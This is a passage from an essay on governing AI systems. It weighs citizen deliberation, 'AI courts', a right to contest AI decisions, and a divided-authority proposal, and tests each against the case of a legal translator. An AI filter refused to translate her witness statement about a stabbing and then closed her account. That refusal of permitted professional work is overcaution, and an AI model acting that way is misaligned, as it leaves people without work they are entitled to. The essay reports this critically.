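Democratic proposals address who should make the rules, a question that legality leaves open. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate on the principles that guide AI systems, and that "AI courts" develop case law to show how the principles apply. Anthropic tried a small version of the citizen deliberation in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a model, and then trained one on the results.

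Abiri's courts could help the translator with Tuesday's refusal. If one of them ruled that a witness statement does not glorify violence, and developers trained their models on the ruling, every legal translator would benefit. The public vote might make things worse for her, because few people have ever needed to translate an account of a stabbing, and a majority could easily prefer a stricter filter. The vote would give her a say in the rule, but a program could still misapply even a sensible rule and close her account, so she would still need the same notice and hearing.

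Other scholars want AI decisions to be contestable. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues for an individual right to challenge them. For the closure, this right is much the same as Waldron's hearing, so it is more a part of legality than an alternative to it. Contestability adds more when people can challenge a system before its release. An association of translators could run its members' documents through a new filter and object to the results. This would give users a small say in design, which Terzis says they lack, and would catch faults that, as douek points out, individual appeals tend to miss. People who belong to no association would have less influence.

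In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing authority more widely. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want checks and balances among the four, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism. They argue that frameworks built on individual rights deal poorly with harms that arise only in aggregate. This is a fair criticism of legality too, since giving the translator a hearing does not help a million readers whose assistants all leave out the same side's view of a strike.

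They stress that calling a system an actor describes what it does and doesn't make it a person. Even so, a company could use the description to say that the system, rather than the company, closed the account. The translator can have the benefits of divided authority without anyone calling the system an actor. One company now writes the rule, runs the filter and hears the appeal. If an independent body heard the appeal, she would get the impartial decision-maker on Waldron's list. But that body might take three months to reach her case, and by then her clients would have found someone else. So she would still need the company to tell her on the first day what she was accused of, and to let her copy her glossaries.
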